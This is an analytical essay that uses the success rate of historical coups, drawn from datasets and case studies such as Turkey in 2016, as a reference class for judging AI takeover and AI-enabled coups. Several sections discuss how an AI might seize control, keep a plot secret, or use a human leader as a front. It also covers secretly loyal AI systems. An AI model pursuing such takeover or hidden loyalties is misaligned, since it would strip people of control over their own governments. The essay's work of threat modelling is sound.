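# Why Coups Fail, and What Their Success Rate Says About AI Takeover

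## What a coup is and why it is compared with AI takeover

A coup d'état, or coup, is an illegal seizure of a country's government by people who already belong to the state, most often army officers. Political scientists have catalogued several hundred attempts since the Second World War, about half of which failed. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) study coups because they show a small group taking control of a whole country, sometimes within hours, and because nobody has yet seen AI systems do this. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats the Chilean military's overthrow of President Salvador Allende in 1973 as a precedent for a sudden AI takeover, but notes that humans alone carried it out. How much we can learn from such precedents depends first on which events we include.

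### Which events count as coups

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) compares the definitions in 14 earlier studies, then defines a coup attempt as an illegal, overt move by soldiers or other insiders of the state to remove the person who heads the government. The Argentine military's action in 1959 does not count because it forced the cabinet to resign but left President Frondizi in office. A Thai general who bluntly advised his prime minister to step down in 2008 did not attempt a coup either, because he broke no law. Foreign governments may help, as the CIA did in Iran in 1953, but the main actors must come from inside the country's own state, so the Tanzanian army's removal of Idi Amin from Uganda in 1979 does not count.

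The insiders who attempt a coup need not be soldiers. In 1962 Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, tried to seize power and failed because too few soldiers backed him. Powell and Thyne argue that a list limited to military plotters would miss cases like his and so be biased towards successes, since civilians often start a coup and the army decides later whether it works. Marshall and Marshall (2019), in *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2018 Codebook*, use a slightly different definition. They also require a substantial change in the government's policies, which Powell and Thyne do not.

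A coup plot is a plan for a coup that the authorities exposed, or the plotters abandoned, before any overt move. In October 2000 the Haitian government announced that it had foiled a plot and arrested eight senior police officers. Nobody had moved against the government, and it is unclear whether anybody would have. Powell and Thyne exclude plots, partly because large news organisations often miss them and partly because governments have reason to invent them as a pretext for repression. Marshall and Marshall list plots but are less confident in their coverage of them, and the Cline Center at the University of Illinois records "conspiracy" as a separate category from realized and unrealized coups. From here on, a success rate means successful coups divided by coup attempts, excluding plots unless otherwise noted.

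Several other kinds of upheaval look like coups but have different causes and odds. In a mutiny, soldiers or police defy their superiors without trying to replace the government. Nepalese police once rebelled against their officers over poor food rations, but Prime Minister Koirala's position was never in question. John Chin, who leads the team behind the Colpus coup dataset, explains in allAfrica's *Madagascar's Military Power Grab Shows Africa's Coup Problem Isn't Restricted* (2025) that even mutineers who march on the presidential palace to demand better pay are not necessarily attempting a coup.

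In an assassination, the killers remove the ruler but either have no plan to take over the government or come from outside it. Powell and Thyne classify the 1994 killing of Rwanda's President Habyarimana as an assassination, but investigators still disagree about who shot down his aircraft. If the killers were insiders who planned to rule, the classification would have to change. The 1958 murder of King Faisal II of Iraq is a clearer case. It counts as part of a coup because his killers belonged to a conspiracy within the state.

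In a revolution, a mass movement brings down the government. Young protesters did this in Nepal in September 2025 while the army stayed in its barracks. A month later, similar protests took place in Madagascar, but an elite army unit joined the demonstrators, the president fled, and the unit's commander claimed the interim presidency. Chin classifies the events in Madagascar as a coup, but not those in Nepal, because soldiers helped take power only in Madagascar. The classification doesn't depend on how violent the protests were.

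In a civil war, an armed organisation from outside the state fights the government's forces, usually for months or years. Nicaragua's President Somoza fled in July 1979 after a long war with the Sandinista rebels, so Marshall and Marshall record a rebel victory.

In a self-coup, a leader illegally extends his own power. In April 1992, President Alberto Fujimori of Peru dissolved Congress, suspended the constitution and ruled by decree. Cameron (1998) examines this case alongside events in Guatemala and Russia in *Self-Coups*. In *Power Grabs from the Top*, Goldsmith (2024) distinguishes such rapid moves from ordinary coups, in which other members of the elite try to topple the leader, and notes that they overlap with the slower, half-legal ways in which incumbents gather power. Goldsmith verified 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022. None of them belongs in a count of coup attempts, because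 the person seizing power was already the sitting executive.

### What every coup has to get through

Coups vary a great deal, but all plotters face the same four stages. They have to keep the plan secret, remove the ruler or isolate him from those who carry out his orders, win over the rest of the armed forces, and hold on to power.

A coup needs many people to act together, as Chin points out, and the leader must not find out. Secrecy is difficult because every new recruit strengthens the conspiracy but is also one more person who might talk. The alleged Haitian plot of 2000, if it was real, ended at this stage.

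Isolating the ruler matters because a leader who is still free can go on giving orders, which shows every officer that the government has not fallen. Plotters who hold the palace still do not control the army, most of which has taken no side in a typical coup. Chin writes that force is rarely decisive and that these neutral officers and units, or fence-sitters, wait to see who will prevail, then generally join the plotters if they expect them to win and oppose them if they expect them to lose. The outcome therefore depends partly on what the fence-sitters expect it to be. In the Dominican Republic in January 1962, General Echevarria moved against the governing Council of State, but the attempt collapsed within 48 hours and his own men arrested him.

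The last stage of a coup is holding power, and scholars have to decide how long the plotters must hold it for the coup to count as successful. The Soviet officials who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 kept him from power for three days, which few people would call success. Powell and Thyne require seven days, and Marshall and Marshall require a month.

An attempt that appears in the record has already stayed secret at least until its first overt move. If the remaining three stages were equally hard and independent of one another, plotters who win half the time would get through each stage about 79% of the time, since 0.79 cubed is roughly a half. Real stages are not independent, because capturing a president helps to persuade the undecided, and his escape can lose them all at once. Still, a middling overall success rate is compatible with fairly good performance at every stage.

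### Estimating from past cases

A reference class is a set of past cases from which someone estimates the chance of a new one. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman came upon the method by accident in the 1970s, while leading a team that was writing a school textbook on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year, he asked each member to write down privately how long the draft would take to finish. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared after reaching the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He also rated Kahneman's team as slightly below average. The team took eight more years to finish the book, and nobody ever used it.

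Fox supplied a baseline prediction, a forecast based only on the category a case belongs to. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman recommends starting there and then adjusting for the details of the case, which here made the forecast a little more pessimistic. He attributes the accuracy of Fox's figures to luck and claims only that a properly chosen category shows roughly where the answer lies. Planners of large projects have taken up the same idea. In 2005 the American Planning Association encouraged them to use it alongside their traditional methods, particularly for projects that are not routine, according to *From Nobel Prize to project management*.

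The result depends heavily on which cases are chosen. If Fox had recalled only the teams whose books reached the schools, he would have reported no failures instead of 40%. If he had thought of teams revising an existing textbook, their schedules would probably have been much shorter, and Kahneman's colleagues would have felt that their estimate of two years was about right. Neither mistake would have been arithmetical. A list of coups that omits the plots the authorities broke up leaves out failures in the same way, and a list of coups by human beings may mislead us about an AI as the revisions would have misled Kahneman's team.

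An event belongs to many classes, and none is the neutral choice for estimating its probability. A single flight belongs to the class of all flights, of flights by that model of aircraft and of flights by that airline in the past ten years, and the crash rate may differ in each. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that it affects every main account of probability, including those that treat a probability as a degree of belief rather than a frequency, so a forecaster can't avoid it by switching accounts. She can say which class she chose and why, and check how much the answer changes when she chooses another. The problem is harder for AI takeover than for flights, because there are no earlier takeovers and every available class consists of other kinds of events.

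### AI takeover and AI-enabled coup

An AI takeover happens when AI systems seize control from humans for their own ends. An AI-enabled coup happens when a few people use AI systems to seize power. *AI-enabled coups* considers systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. It identifies three sources of danger: an AI workforce loyal to one leader, AI systems secretly loyal to someone, and a few people's exclusive access to the most capable systems. It argues that the harm would come about in similar ways in a coup and a takeover, and that many of the same precautions would help against both, including audits of AI systems for hidden loyalties.

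For anyone using the record of past coups to think about AI takeover, though, the differences between the two matter more than the similarities. One difference is position, meaning the rank, command and access that plotters hold before they act. The plotters in an AI-enabled coup would have position, as a general does. An AI acting for itself would have only the access that people had given it or that it had managed to acquire. How much access that would be depends on how the AI was deployed, and can't be determined from past coups.

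The word "coup" also has a broader meaning in the AI literature than among scholars of coups. *AI-enabled coups* identifies leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to carry one out. Only the military officials clearly fit Powell and Thyne's definition. A head of state who used AI to escape legal limits would be carrying out a self-coup, and the chief executive of a private AI company is not part of the state. A success rate of about half is therefore a natural starting point only for coups by military officials.

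AI would also play different roles in a human coup and an AI takeover. Even dictators today depend on soldiers, officials and workers who can refuse to cooperate. A human leader with a loyal AI workforce could do without many of them, and so would face fewer people waiting to see who wins. But the leader would still make the decisions and could still make mistakes. In a takeover, the AI would make the decisions, and it might still need the cooperation of people who would have strong reasons to refuse once they understood what it was doing. Evidence that AI would help a human seize power is therefore weak evidence that an AI could do so without a human leader.

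The boundary between a human coup and an AI takeover is sometimes unclear. In the discussion beneath *AI-enabled coups*, one participant imagines a human leader who believes he is in charge while the AI systems are almost guaranteed to end up in control, and asks which kind of takeover that would be. By the definitions above, it is an AI takeover if the systems are pursuing their own goals and using him as a front, though outsiders might not be able to tell at the time. A human plotter might also make this outcome more likely, because he would have to trust AI systems to seize power while most of the people who could check on them opposed him.

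### What the failures were made of

If about half of coup attempts fail, an AI that made fewer mistakes than human plotters might succeed much more often, depending on why those attempts failed. Some failed through execution error, meaning the plotters bungled the plan. Some failed through exposure, when the authorities discovered the plot through a leak or surveillance and the plotters had to move too early or with too few people. Some failed through miscoordination, when enough officers would have been willing to act but did not act together. Others failed because of defender strength, the government side's capacity and will to defeat even a competent attempt.

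Suppose 50 of 100 coup attempts failed. If 40 failed because of the plotters' own errors, leaks and miscoordination, and 10 because of strong defenders, then plotters who made none of those mistakes could have succeeded in up to 90. If mistakes caused only 10 of the failures and strong defenders caused 40, they could have succeeded in at most 60. Both figures are upper limits because a failure can have more than one cause, and defenders might have stopped some of the plots even without the mistakes. Both also assume that plotters who make no mistakes start from the same position as the officers who attempted the coups.

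Estimating how reliable an AI would have to be therefore starts with counting coup attempts and their outcomes. That count has to be corrected for plots that never became attempts and for plotters choosing their moment. The next step is to work out what decides a coup once it has begun, and how much the result depends on the leaders' rank, the quality of their plan and the government's defences. The last step before the calculation is to sort the failures by cause and decide which causes would also apply to an AI.

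## Counting coup attempts and successes

Three research teams publish worldwide lists of coups, which readers can use to calculate a success rate. Powell and Thyne counted 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. They have kept adding to their list, which held 491 attempts and 245 successes by 2023.

The Colpus dataset is longer because it starts in 1946. Chin, Carter and Wright (2021) introduced it in *The Varieties of Coups D'état* because no worldwide list recorded who the plotters were, what they wanted and how they were connected to the regime they attacked. Chin reported in allAfrica in October 2025 that it contained 601 attempts, 299 of them successful.

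The largest list is the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*. Version 2.2.2 covers 1945 to early 2026 and includes 472 realized coups and 408 failed attempts. It also includes 281 conspiracies, which the rates below exclude because they were only plots.

| List | Years | Who counts as a plotter | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne, 2011 paper | 1950–2010 | Soldiers and other insiders of the state | 457 | 227 | 49.7% |
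| Powell and Thyne, updated | 1950–2023 | The same | 491 | 245 | 49.9% |
| Colpus | 1946–2025 | Security personnel and civilian officials | 601 | 299 | 49.8% |
| Cline Center | 1945–early 2026 | Soldiers and officials, but also rebels, dissidents and rulers extending their own power | 880 | 472 | 53.6% |

### How the lists came about

Powell and Thyne merged 14 earlier lists of possible coups, which gave them 2,141 entries, or 1,259 after they combined entries for the same event. They confirmed 450 of these, excluded the other 809, and added seven from news reports. Among the excluded events, they could find no evidence that anything had happened in 171 cases and no overt move in 167. Another 153 were rebel or insurgent fighting, and 52 were self-coups. They excluded nearly twice as many events as they kept, so a success rate depends heavily on the rules for what counts as a coup attempt.

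The lists also draw on one another. The Center for Systemic Peace, which publishes Marshall and Marshall's list, checked it against Powell and Thyne's in 2011 and added some of their cases, according to CSP's *Coup Data Codebook* (2018). The Cline Center built its first version from five older sources and later added Powell and Thyne's events. Since January 2025 it has added 66 events that Powell and Thyne had discarded and 47 that it found in Colpus. It is not surprising that Powell and Thyne and Colpus agree to within a quarter of a percentage point, since they mostly count the same events. A mistake in an old list can also carry over into several new ones.

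One such mistake probably makes coups look a little more successful than they are. Three of the 14 lists that Powell and Thyne merged recorded only successful coups, according to their codebook, so failed attempts had fewer ways of getting into the merged list. Failed attempts are also harder to find, because a brief exchange of fire at a barracks may not be reported as widely as a change of ruler.

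Powell and Thyne tested for gaps in news coverage by checking whether the events they couldn't verify were concentrated in particular regions or decades, and found no statistically significant pattern. That is reassuring about the events somebody had listed, but the test can't detect attempts that nobody listed, most of which were presumably failures. If Colpus is missing 30 failed attempts, the true success rate is 299 out of 631, or 47.4%.

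The Cline Center's success rate is 3.8 percentage points higher than that of Colpus, although the two lists cover almost the same years. The Cline Center has 173 more successes and 106 more failures. If its list consisted of everything in Colpus plus some extra events, 62% of the extra events would be successes. The Cline Center's list does not contain every event in Colpus, but its broader coverage adds more successes than failures.

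Self-coups may be part of the reason, since a ruler who already commands the army presumably has better odds than an officer who still has to win it over. The Cline Center includes them as "auto-coups", and it labels the attack on the United States Capitol on 6 January 2021 as both an auto-coup and a dissident coup. But the totals alone do not show how much each type of event adds. The narrower lists are better for estimating how often state insiders manage to remove a ruler.

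### What counts as success

Powell and Thyne took their seven-day threshold from earlier scholars and admit that it is somewhat arbitrary. It determines whether a coup that is soon reversed counts as a success.

On 12 April 2002, for example, Venezuelan officers captured President Hugo Chávez and removed him from office, and a business leader, Pedro Carmona, took over the presidency. Soldiers loyal to Chávez brought him back about two days later. Under the seven-day rule the coup failed, so the list gives it the same code as an attempt in which the plotters never entered the palace.

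The seven-day rule counts a coup as a success if the plotters hold power past the seventh day, even if they lose it later. Paul-Henri Damiba took power in Burkina Faso in January 2022 and lost it about eight months later, in September, to Ibrahim Traoré, who still ruled the country in 2026, according to allAfrica's *The Palace Guard Against the Trenches* (2026). The rule counts both coups as successes. A success rate of one half is therefore the chance of holding power for a week, and the chance of keeping it for years must be lower.

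The political scientist Rosemary O'Kane counted a coup as successful if it installed a government of the conspirators' choosing, with no minimum time in power. Powell and Thyne rejected this rule because plotters do not always want to govern. The officers who overthrew the president of Mauritania in 2005, for example, held elections and barred members of the military from standing. Applying the rule would also require knowing what plotters really intended, which is difficult because coup leaders nearly always claim to be acting for democracy. Powell and Thyne's current definition allows either the perpetrators "or their agents" to hold power, which covers soldiers who hand the presidency to a civilian.

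Reclassifying a few coup attempts would barely change the success rate. In a list of 601 attempts, changing one from success to failure lowers the rate by a sixth of a percentage point, so it would take 24 such changes to lower it by four points.

### Chance and definitions

Four points is also about the margin of sampling error. Although a list of every known coup attempt is not an ordinary random sample, we can think of each attempt as having had some chance of succeeding, so the same underlying odds could have produced a somewhat different record. The standard error of a proportion is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the rate and n the number of cases. With p at 0.498 and n at 601, it is 2.04 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the Colpus figure is 49.8%, plus or minus 4.0 points, or roughly 46% to 54%.

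This calculation treats the attempts as independent, but one attempt in a country often leads to another, so the real uncertainty is probably a little larger.

Colpus and the Cline Center differ by 3.8 points, almost as much as the sampling error on one side. Chance cannot be the main explanation, because the two datasets largely cover the same history. The difference in definitions changes the result about as much as chance could. Collecting more cases would shrink the sampling error but not this disagreement.

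### Regions, periods and countries

An average of one half might conceal places where coups nearly always work and others where they nearly always fail. Powell and Thyne break down their 457 attempts by region:

| Region | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 169 | 51.5% |
| Americas | 145 | 48.3% |
| Middle East | 72 | 45.8% |
| Asia | 59 | 55.9% |
| Europe | 12 | 33.3% |

Europe's figure rests on four successes in 12 attempts, too few to mean much. Among the other four regions, the largest gap is the ten points between Asia and the Middle East. With so few cases in each, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 17 points. Africa has had far more coups than most regions, but its success rate is no higher. By the totals Chin gives in allAfrica, 111 of 225 attempts succeeded in Africa (49.3%), which leaves 188 successes in 376 attempts everywhere else (50%).

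The number of attempts has changed much more over time than the success rate. Attempts peaked in the mid-1960s, with 12 successful coups in each of 1963 and 1966. Smaller peaks followed in the mid-1970s and early 1990s. From 1950 to 2010 the world averaged about 7.5 attempts a year. Between 2011 and 2023 Powell and Thyne's list grew by 34 attempts, or about 2.6 a year, and 18 of those attempts succeeded. These recent figures are approximate because they come from subtracting one edition of the list from another.

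The success rate of coups peaked around 1970 and 1980, fell until the turn of the century and then rose. Powell and Thyne found that 12 of the 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010 succeeded, and took this as a warning that coups remained a serious threat. But a fair coin gives at least 12 heads in 18 tosses about one time in eight, and 2003 is a natural starting year only in hindsight, because the run of successes began then. With later attempts included, 30 of 52 have succeeded since 2003, or 58%, against 49% before. That difference could be due to chance, though it may be real. People now attempt coups much less often, but the success rate is not evidence that coups have become harder to carry out.

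The paper also gives an average success rate of 48% for the whole period. This figure is probably lower than 49.7% because it averages the yearly rates, so a year with two attempts counts as much as a year with 15. The pooled 49.7% is the right figure for estimating the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

Success rates in individual countries can be much further from one half. Bolivia's is close to the average, with 11 successes in 23 attempts by 2023. But nine of 13 attempts succeeded in Haiti, seven of 20 in Argentina, six of 17 in Sudan, and none of 13 in Venezuela.

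Chance could explain most of this variation. Of the 11 countries with the most attempts, all but Venezuela have success rates within 1.4 standard deviations of one half, which is about the scatter we would expect if each attempt were a coin toss. Haiti's 69% is therefore a poor reason to think that the next coup there is especially likely to succeed. But luck is a poor explanation for Venezuela's 13 straight failures, even with 11 countries to choose from, because a fair coin comes up tails 13 times in a row only once in 8,192 tries. Something about the country, its army or its rulers probably made coups harder there.

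A coup in Venezuela could still succeed. The country's record of 13 failures and no successes is compatible with a chance of success up to about 21%. If the true chance were 20%, plotters would fail 13 times in a row about one time in 18.

### Coups since October 2025

In Madagascar, Colonel Michael Randrianirina took power on 14 October 2025. By Chin's count in allAfrica, this was the tenth successful coup in Africa since 2020, and the ten took place in eight countries. Six weeks later, soldiers in Guinea-Bissau seized power three days after a general election, before officials had announced the results. This brought the total to 11 successful coups in nine countries. The junta had promised civilian rule within a year, but on the coup's first anniversary it postponed elections until November 2028, according to Associated Press' *Guinea-Bissau’s military junta postpones elections until 2028*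 (2026).

Guinea-Bissau is a clear success under any rule about how long the new rulers must hold power, but it may not have been an ordinary coup. President Umaro Sissoco Embaló announced his own overthrow. allAfrica's *Un an après le putsch, la transition militaire s'éternise* (2026) reports that the opposition immediately suspected him of arranging it to avoid losing the election, which he has always denied. In October 2026 Embaló said that he would come home and run for president. The authorities replied that conditions were not safe enough, and began removing his allies from the army and the government. If he did stage the takeover, he soon lost control of it. Powell and Thyne's rules exclude seizures of power by the sitting executive, so a coup that began as a sham would be hard to classify.

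In December 2025 soldiers in Benin declared on television that they had removed President Patrice Talon, but loyal forces defeated them the same day.

On 29 August 2026, soldiers fought forces loyal to Niger's ruling junta for several hours in the capital, Niamey. *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (allAfrica, 2026) calls this an apparent attempt to seize power. A security source told the news agency AFP that the soldiers tried to enter the presidential palace and the presidential guard drove them back. *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (Ehigiator, 2026) also cites a diplomatic source who said that the guard had retaken the air base with Russian help.

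This may not have been a coup attempt. ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026) calls it a mutiny by young soldiers, and most accounts trace it to anger among troops sent to fight jihadists with too little ammunition and too few reinforcements. A mutiny would not belong in the count, but the attack on the palace suggests that at least some of the soldiers wanted to remove the country's leader, General Abdourahamane Tchiani. Powell and Thyne provisionally added it to their list on the day it happened.

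Two other recent reports are more doubtful. Mali's government arrested two generals and more than 50 other military personnel after a reported coup attempt in August 2025. Burkina Faso's government said in January 2026 that it had uncovered a plot and named Damiba, the ruler Traoré had overthrown, as one of the organisers. allAfrica mentions no fighting or attempt to take a building in either case. Unless evidence of an overt move emerges, both count as plots rather than attempts, so the success rate excludes them.

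The events that do count barely change the success rate. If Colpus already included Madagascar, adding a success in Guinea-Bissau and failures in Benin and Niger gives 300 successes in 604 attempts, or 49.7%.

A revision of the older cases could matter more. When Powell and Thyne added Niger, they announced that larger updates in the following weeks would lead to "substantial revisions". Their website still carried that notice in mid-November 2026, with no sign of the new version. The Cline Center's recent additions, which include 66 events that Powell and Thyne had discarded, give some idea of how far such a revision might move the rate. If Powell and Thyne restored those 66 events, their rate would fall from 49.9% to 44% if all were failures and rise to 56% if all were successes. The actual mix would almost certainly put it somewhere in between.

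### The figure to carry forward

A reasonable starting estimate is that an average coup attempt by insiders of the state has a 50% chance of success, with a range of 45% to 55%. Success here means holding power for at least a week. The range is slightly wider than the sampling error of four points either way. Counting unrecorded failures would lower the estimate, while broader definitions of a coup and the higher success rate since 2003 would raise it.

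## Adding the plots that never became attempts

The 50% starting estimate counts only plots in which somebody moved against the government. If 100 groups of officers plan a coup, the authorities catch 25 of them in time, and half of the other 75 succeed, the success rate is 50% per attempt but 37.5% per plot. The 50% rate applies once soldiers are on the move, but the 37.5% rate is better for judging whether a plan will ever lead to power.

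The Cline Center's totals can be used for a rough version of this calculation with real cases. Adding its 281 conspiracies to its 880 attempts lowers the success rate from 53.6% to 40.7%, or 472 successes out of 1,161 events. Conspiracies make up 24% of all events and 41% of the failures. If the same 24% of plots by state insiders never become attempts, the starting estimate of 50% per attempt becomes about 38% per plot. That is a big assumption, because the Cline Center also includes plots by rebels and dissidents, who may be easier or harder to catch than army officers.

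### What the count of plots gets wrong

Plotters who abandon a plan before anyone catches them have good reason to keep quiet, so their plots rarely reach any list. The Cline Center also requires at least two sources for each event, and a plot that came to nothing is less likely to have two than a change of government is. Both gaps make the 40.7% figure too high.

Counting plots that rulers invented to justify purges makes the success rate too low. For example, outsiders had little way to tell whether Mali's arrests in August 2025 had stopped a coup or only removed officers the government distrusted.

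Marshall and Marshall deal with this by coding plots that the authorities "discovered" separately from plots that officials merely alleged, which usually went through a less formal legal process. The separation helps, though a conviction is weak evidence where the ruler controls the courts. The Cline Center has a single category for conspiracies, so readers cannot tell from its totals how many were doubtful.

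The success rate therefore depends on how many real plots there were, which nobody knows:

| Assumption about plots | Plots added | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None counted | 0 | 53.6% |
| Half of the recorded plots were invented | 140 | 46.3% |
| The record is right | 281 | 40.7% |
| One real plot went unrecorded for each recorded one | 562 | 32.7% |
| Three went unrecorded for each recorded one | 1,124 | 23.6% |

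Counting plots removes the difficulty of deciding whether a failure was an attempt or only a plot. In 2024 the Cline Center reclassified an event in Brazil in December 2022 from an attempted coup to a conspiracy. That change slightly raises the success rate per attempt but doesn't affect the rate per plot, because a failed attempt and a failed plot each count once in the denominator.

### A formula for exposure

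A simple model shows how the size and length of a plot affect its chance of discovery. Suppose that each person who knows about the plot has the same small chance, h, of giving it away in any month, whether by informing, by carelessness or by attracting the police. If n people know about it for t months, the chance that the authorities discover it is

P = 1 − exp(−h·n·t)

The product n·t is the number of person-months during which somebody could give the plot away. If h is 0.5%, 20 people plotting for six months accumulate 120 person-months, so h·n·t is 0.6 and the chance of exposure is 1 − exp(−0.6), or 45%. Five people plotting for six months accumulate 30 person-months, and their chance of exposure is 14%.

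These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured h for coup plots, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Risk per person-month | 5 people, six months | 20 people, six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 11% |
| 0.5% | 14% | 45% |
| 2% | 45% | 91% |

The model also assumes that everybody joins at the start. If a plot grows steadily from five people to 20 over the six months, it accumulates only 75 person-months, and the risk at 0.5% is 31%. More seriously, the model leaves out people who hear of the plan and refuse to join, and who have less reason to keep it secret.

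The Cline Center's figures don't determine h, the monthly risk of exposure per person. If the 24% of its events that ended as conspiracies were all exposed, the average plot would have had an h·n·t of about 0.28. With h at 0.5%, that is 55 person-months, or nine people plotting for about six months. The figures fit 18 people over the same six months equally well if h is half as large.

### Grimes's estimates of how long secrets last

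Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to measure a similar risk. To test claims such as the one that NASA faked the moon landings, he asked how long so many people could have kept quiet. He assumed that one leak ends a conspiracy and that each of N members has a probability p of leaking in a year. The yearly rate of failure is then φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N, and the chance of exposure within t years is L = 1 − exp(−φ·t). For a small group, φ is almost exactly N times p, so this is the same formula as the one above, with years in place of months.

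He estimated p from three real scandals, assuming that each conspiracy had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out:

| Case | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the US National Security Agency's surveillance of internet users | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee, where US health officials left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
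| Unsound forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes used the lowest figure, which favours the conspirators, and still found that a group could have only about 2,500 members if it wanted to keep its risk of exposure below 5% for five years, or 1,257 for ten years. A moon-landing hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would have had a 95% chance of exposure within 3.7 years.

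Three days after publication, a reader found a mathematical error. For conspiracies whose members die or leave, Grimes had applied the failure rate at the end of a period to the whole period. Some of his curves for the probability of exposure therefore rose and then fell, as if an exposed conspiracy could become secret again. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016) compared this to dead patients coming back to life. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced φ·t with the sum of the changing rate over time, much as one adds up person-months when a plot grows. His main results did not change, because they assumed constant membership.

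Other readers thought the correction left little of value. Martin Robbins objected that one of the three estimates was more than 50 times the other two, so they could not support a general value of p. The paper's handling editor, Chris Bauch, replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the most cautious one. Bauch's defence works for the moon landings, where the lowest estimate is enough to make the point, but it doesn't help anyone who needs to know the value of p.

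The correction still treats φ as a probability, which can't exceed 1 a year, so in the model no conspiracy, however large, has more than a 39% chance of exposure within six months. The results for very large groups therefore depend on the unit of time. The 2016 paper estimates that a conspiracy of 714,000 drug company employees would take 3.17 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, uses weeks instead of years and estimates that a group only a quarter larger would take 45 weeks. The choice of unit hardly matters for a plot of a few dozen people.

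The philosopher Kurtis Hagen makes the fullest case against the model in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022). He argues that all three cases came to light, so they are no evidence about conspiracies that never did. Grimes also counted everyone at whole institutions as conspirators, though most of the staff may have known nothing. If only 300 of the 30,000 people at the National Security Agency knew about PRISM, the risk of a leak per person would be about 100 times higher than Grimes estimated.

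One leak is also not always enough to expose a secret. Mark Klein, a technician at the phone company AT&T, alleged in 2006 that the company was giving the agency access to vast amounts of data, but little happened until Edward Snowden produced documents in 2013. Hagen also objects that the Tuskegee study deceived its subjects from 1932, so the secret lasted 40 years, not 25. Using 40 years lowers that estimate of p from 4.2 to 2.6 per million. But Hagen goes too far in treating Tuskegee as proof that the analysis fails, because under Grimes's own lowest estimate, a conspiracy of 6,700 people has about a one in three chance of lasting 40 years.

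All of Grimes's values for h are too low for a coup plot. Even at his highest estimate, 20 people plotting for six months would have about a 0.25% chance of a leak. If that were right, governments would almost never uncover coup plots, yet the Cline Center has recorded 281 conspiracies. Coup plotters probably leak far more because an officer who informs can save his own life and career. The authorities are also looking for them, and Grimes deliberately excluded outside detection from his model.

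### Why recruiting cuts both ways

The exposure formula shows when the added strength of more recruits is worth the risk that one of them talks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a coup by five people would succeed 30% of the time once launched, and a coup by 20 people 60% of the time. With h at 0.5% and six months of preparation, the larger plot has the better overall chance of success, 33% against 26%. With h at 2%, the larger plot's chance falls to 5% and the smaller plot's to 16%.

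In both situations, data on attempts alone would show success rates of 30% for small plots and 60% for large ones, suggesting that large plots do better. That is true of the plots that reached an attempt, but not of all plots when h is 2%. The same formula would apply to AI systems, but their h might be very different.

Mass protests can ease the trade-off. Chin writes in allAfrica that protests like those in Madagascar give plotters cover, as well as a motive and an opportunity.

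### Turkey, July 2016

A man the plotters wanted to use leaked the 2016 Turkish coup plot, but they acted anyway. Esen (2020) counts four times that Turkey's armed forces toppled civilian governments between 1960 and 1997, and failed attempts in 1962 and 1963. On 15 July 2016, a faction of officers tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. The government blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a US-based cleric who had been Erdoğan's ally until 2012.

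The informer was an army pilot whom the Turkish press identifies only as Major O.K. His testimony appears in Hürriyet Daily News' *New details on tipoff to MİT on July 15*. The army called him back from holiday on 13 July. Another major then told him that he would be flying that night in an operation to seize Hakan Fidan, the head of the national intelligence agency (MİT), and that there would be bloodshed. O.K. went to the agency's headquarters at 2:20 p.m. on 15 July and said, by his own account, that this could be a coup.

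Fidan told the chief of the general staff, Hulusi Akar, at about 4 p.m., according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Intelligence failure in the coup attempt?*. At 6:30 p.m. Akar ordered all units nationwide to stop moving aircraft and armoured vehicles. The order also warned the plotters, and unnamed security sources told the newspaper that they expected arrest and brought the start forward from 3 a.m. to 9 p.m. At 9 p.m. Akar's military secretary and guards seized him in his office.

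The early start disrupted the rest of the plan, according to Al-Monitor's *How they blew the coup* (2016). The commandos sent to capture Erdoğan at his hotel in Marmaris had handed in their phones, so nobody could tell them the new time. They arrived at about 3 a.m., as originally planned, after he had left. A junior officer had killed Brigadier General Semih Terzi, a leading plotter, early in the attempt, and loosely connected groups then acted without central control. In Istanbul, the commander of the First Army cleared the plotters from the airport, which allowed Erdoğan to leave Marmaris. According to Anadolu Agency's official timeline, the government had put down the coup by 8:02 p.m. on 16 July.

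The sources disagree about several of the times. The comparison also includes DW's *Questions abound, one year after Turkey's coup that wasn't* (2017) and The Sofia Globe's *Turkey coup said to have started earlier than planned* (2016), which cites officers who spoke anonymously to the broadcaster VOA.

| Event | Reported times |
|---|---|
| The informer reaches the intelligence agency | 2:20 p.m. (his testimony); 2:45 p.m. (DW); about 3 p.m. (security sources in Hürriyet Daily News) |
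| Planned start | 3 a.m. (Hürriyet Daily News); dawn (The Sofia Globe) |
| Actual start | 9 p.m. (Hürriyet Daily News); about 10 p.m. (Anadolu Agency) |
| Erdoğan learns of it | About 8 p.m. (Hürriyet Daily News); between 8 and 9 p.m. (DW) |

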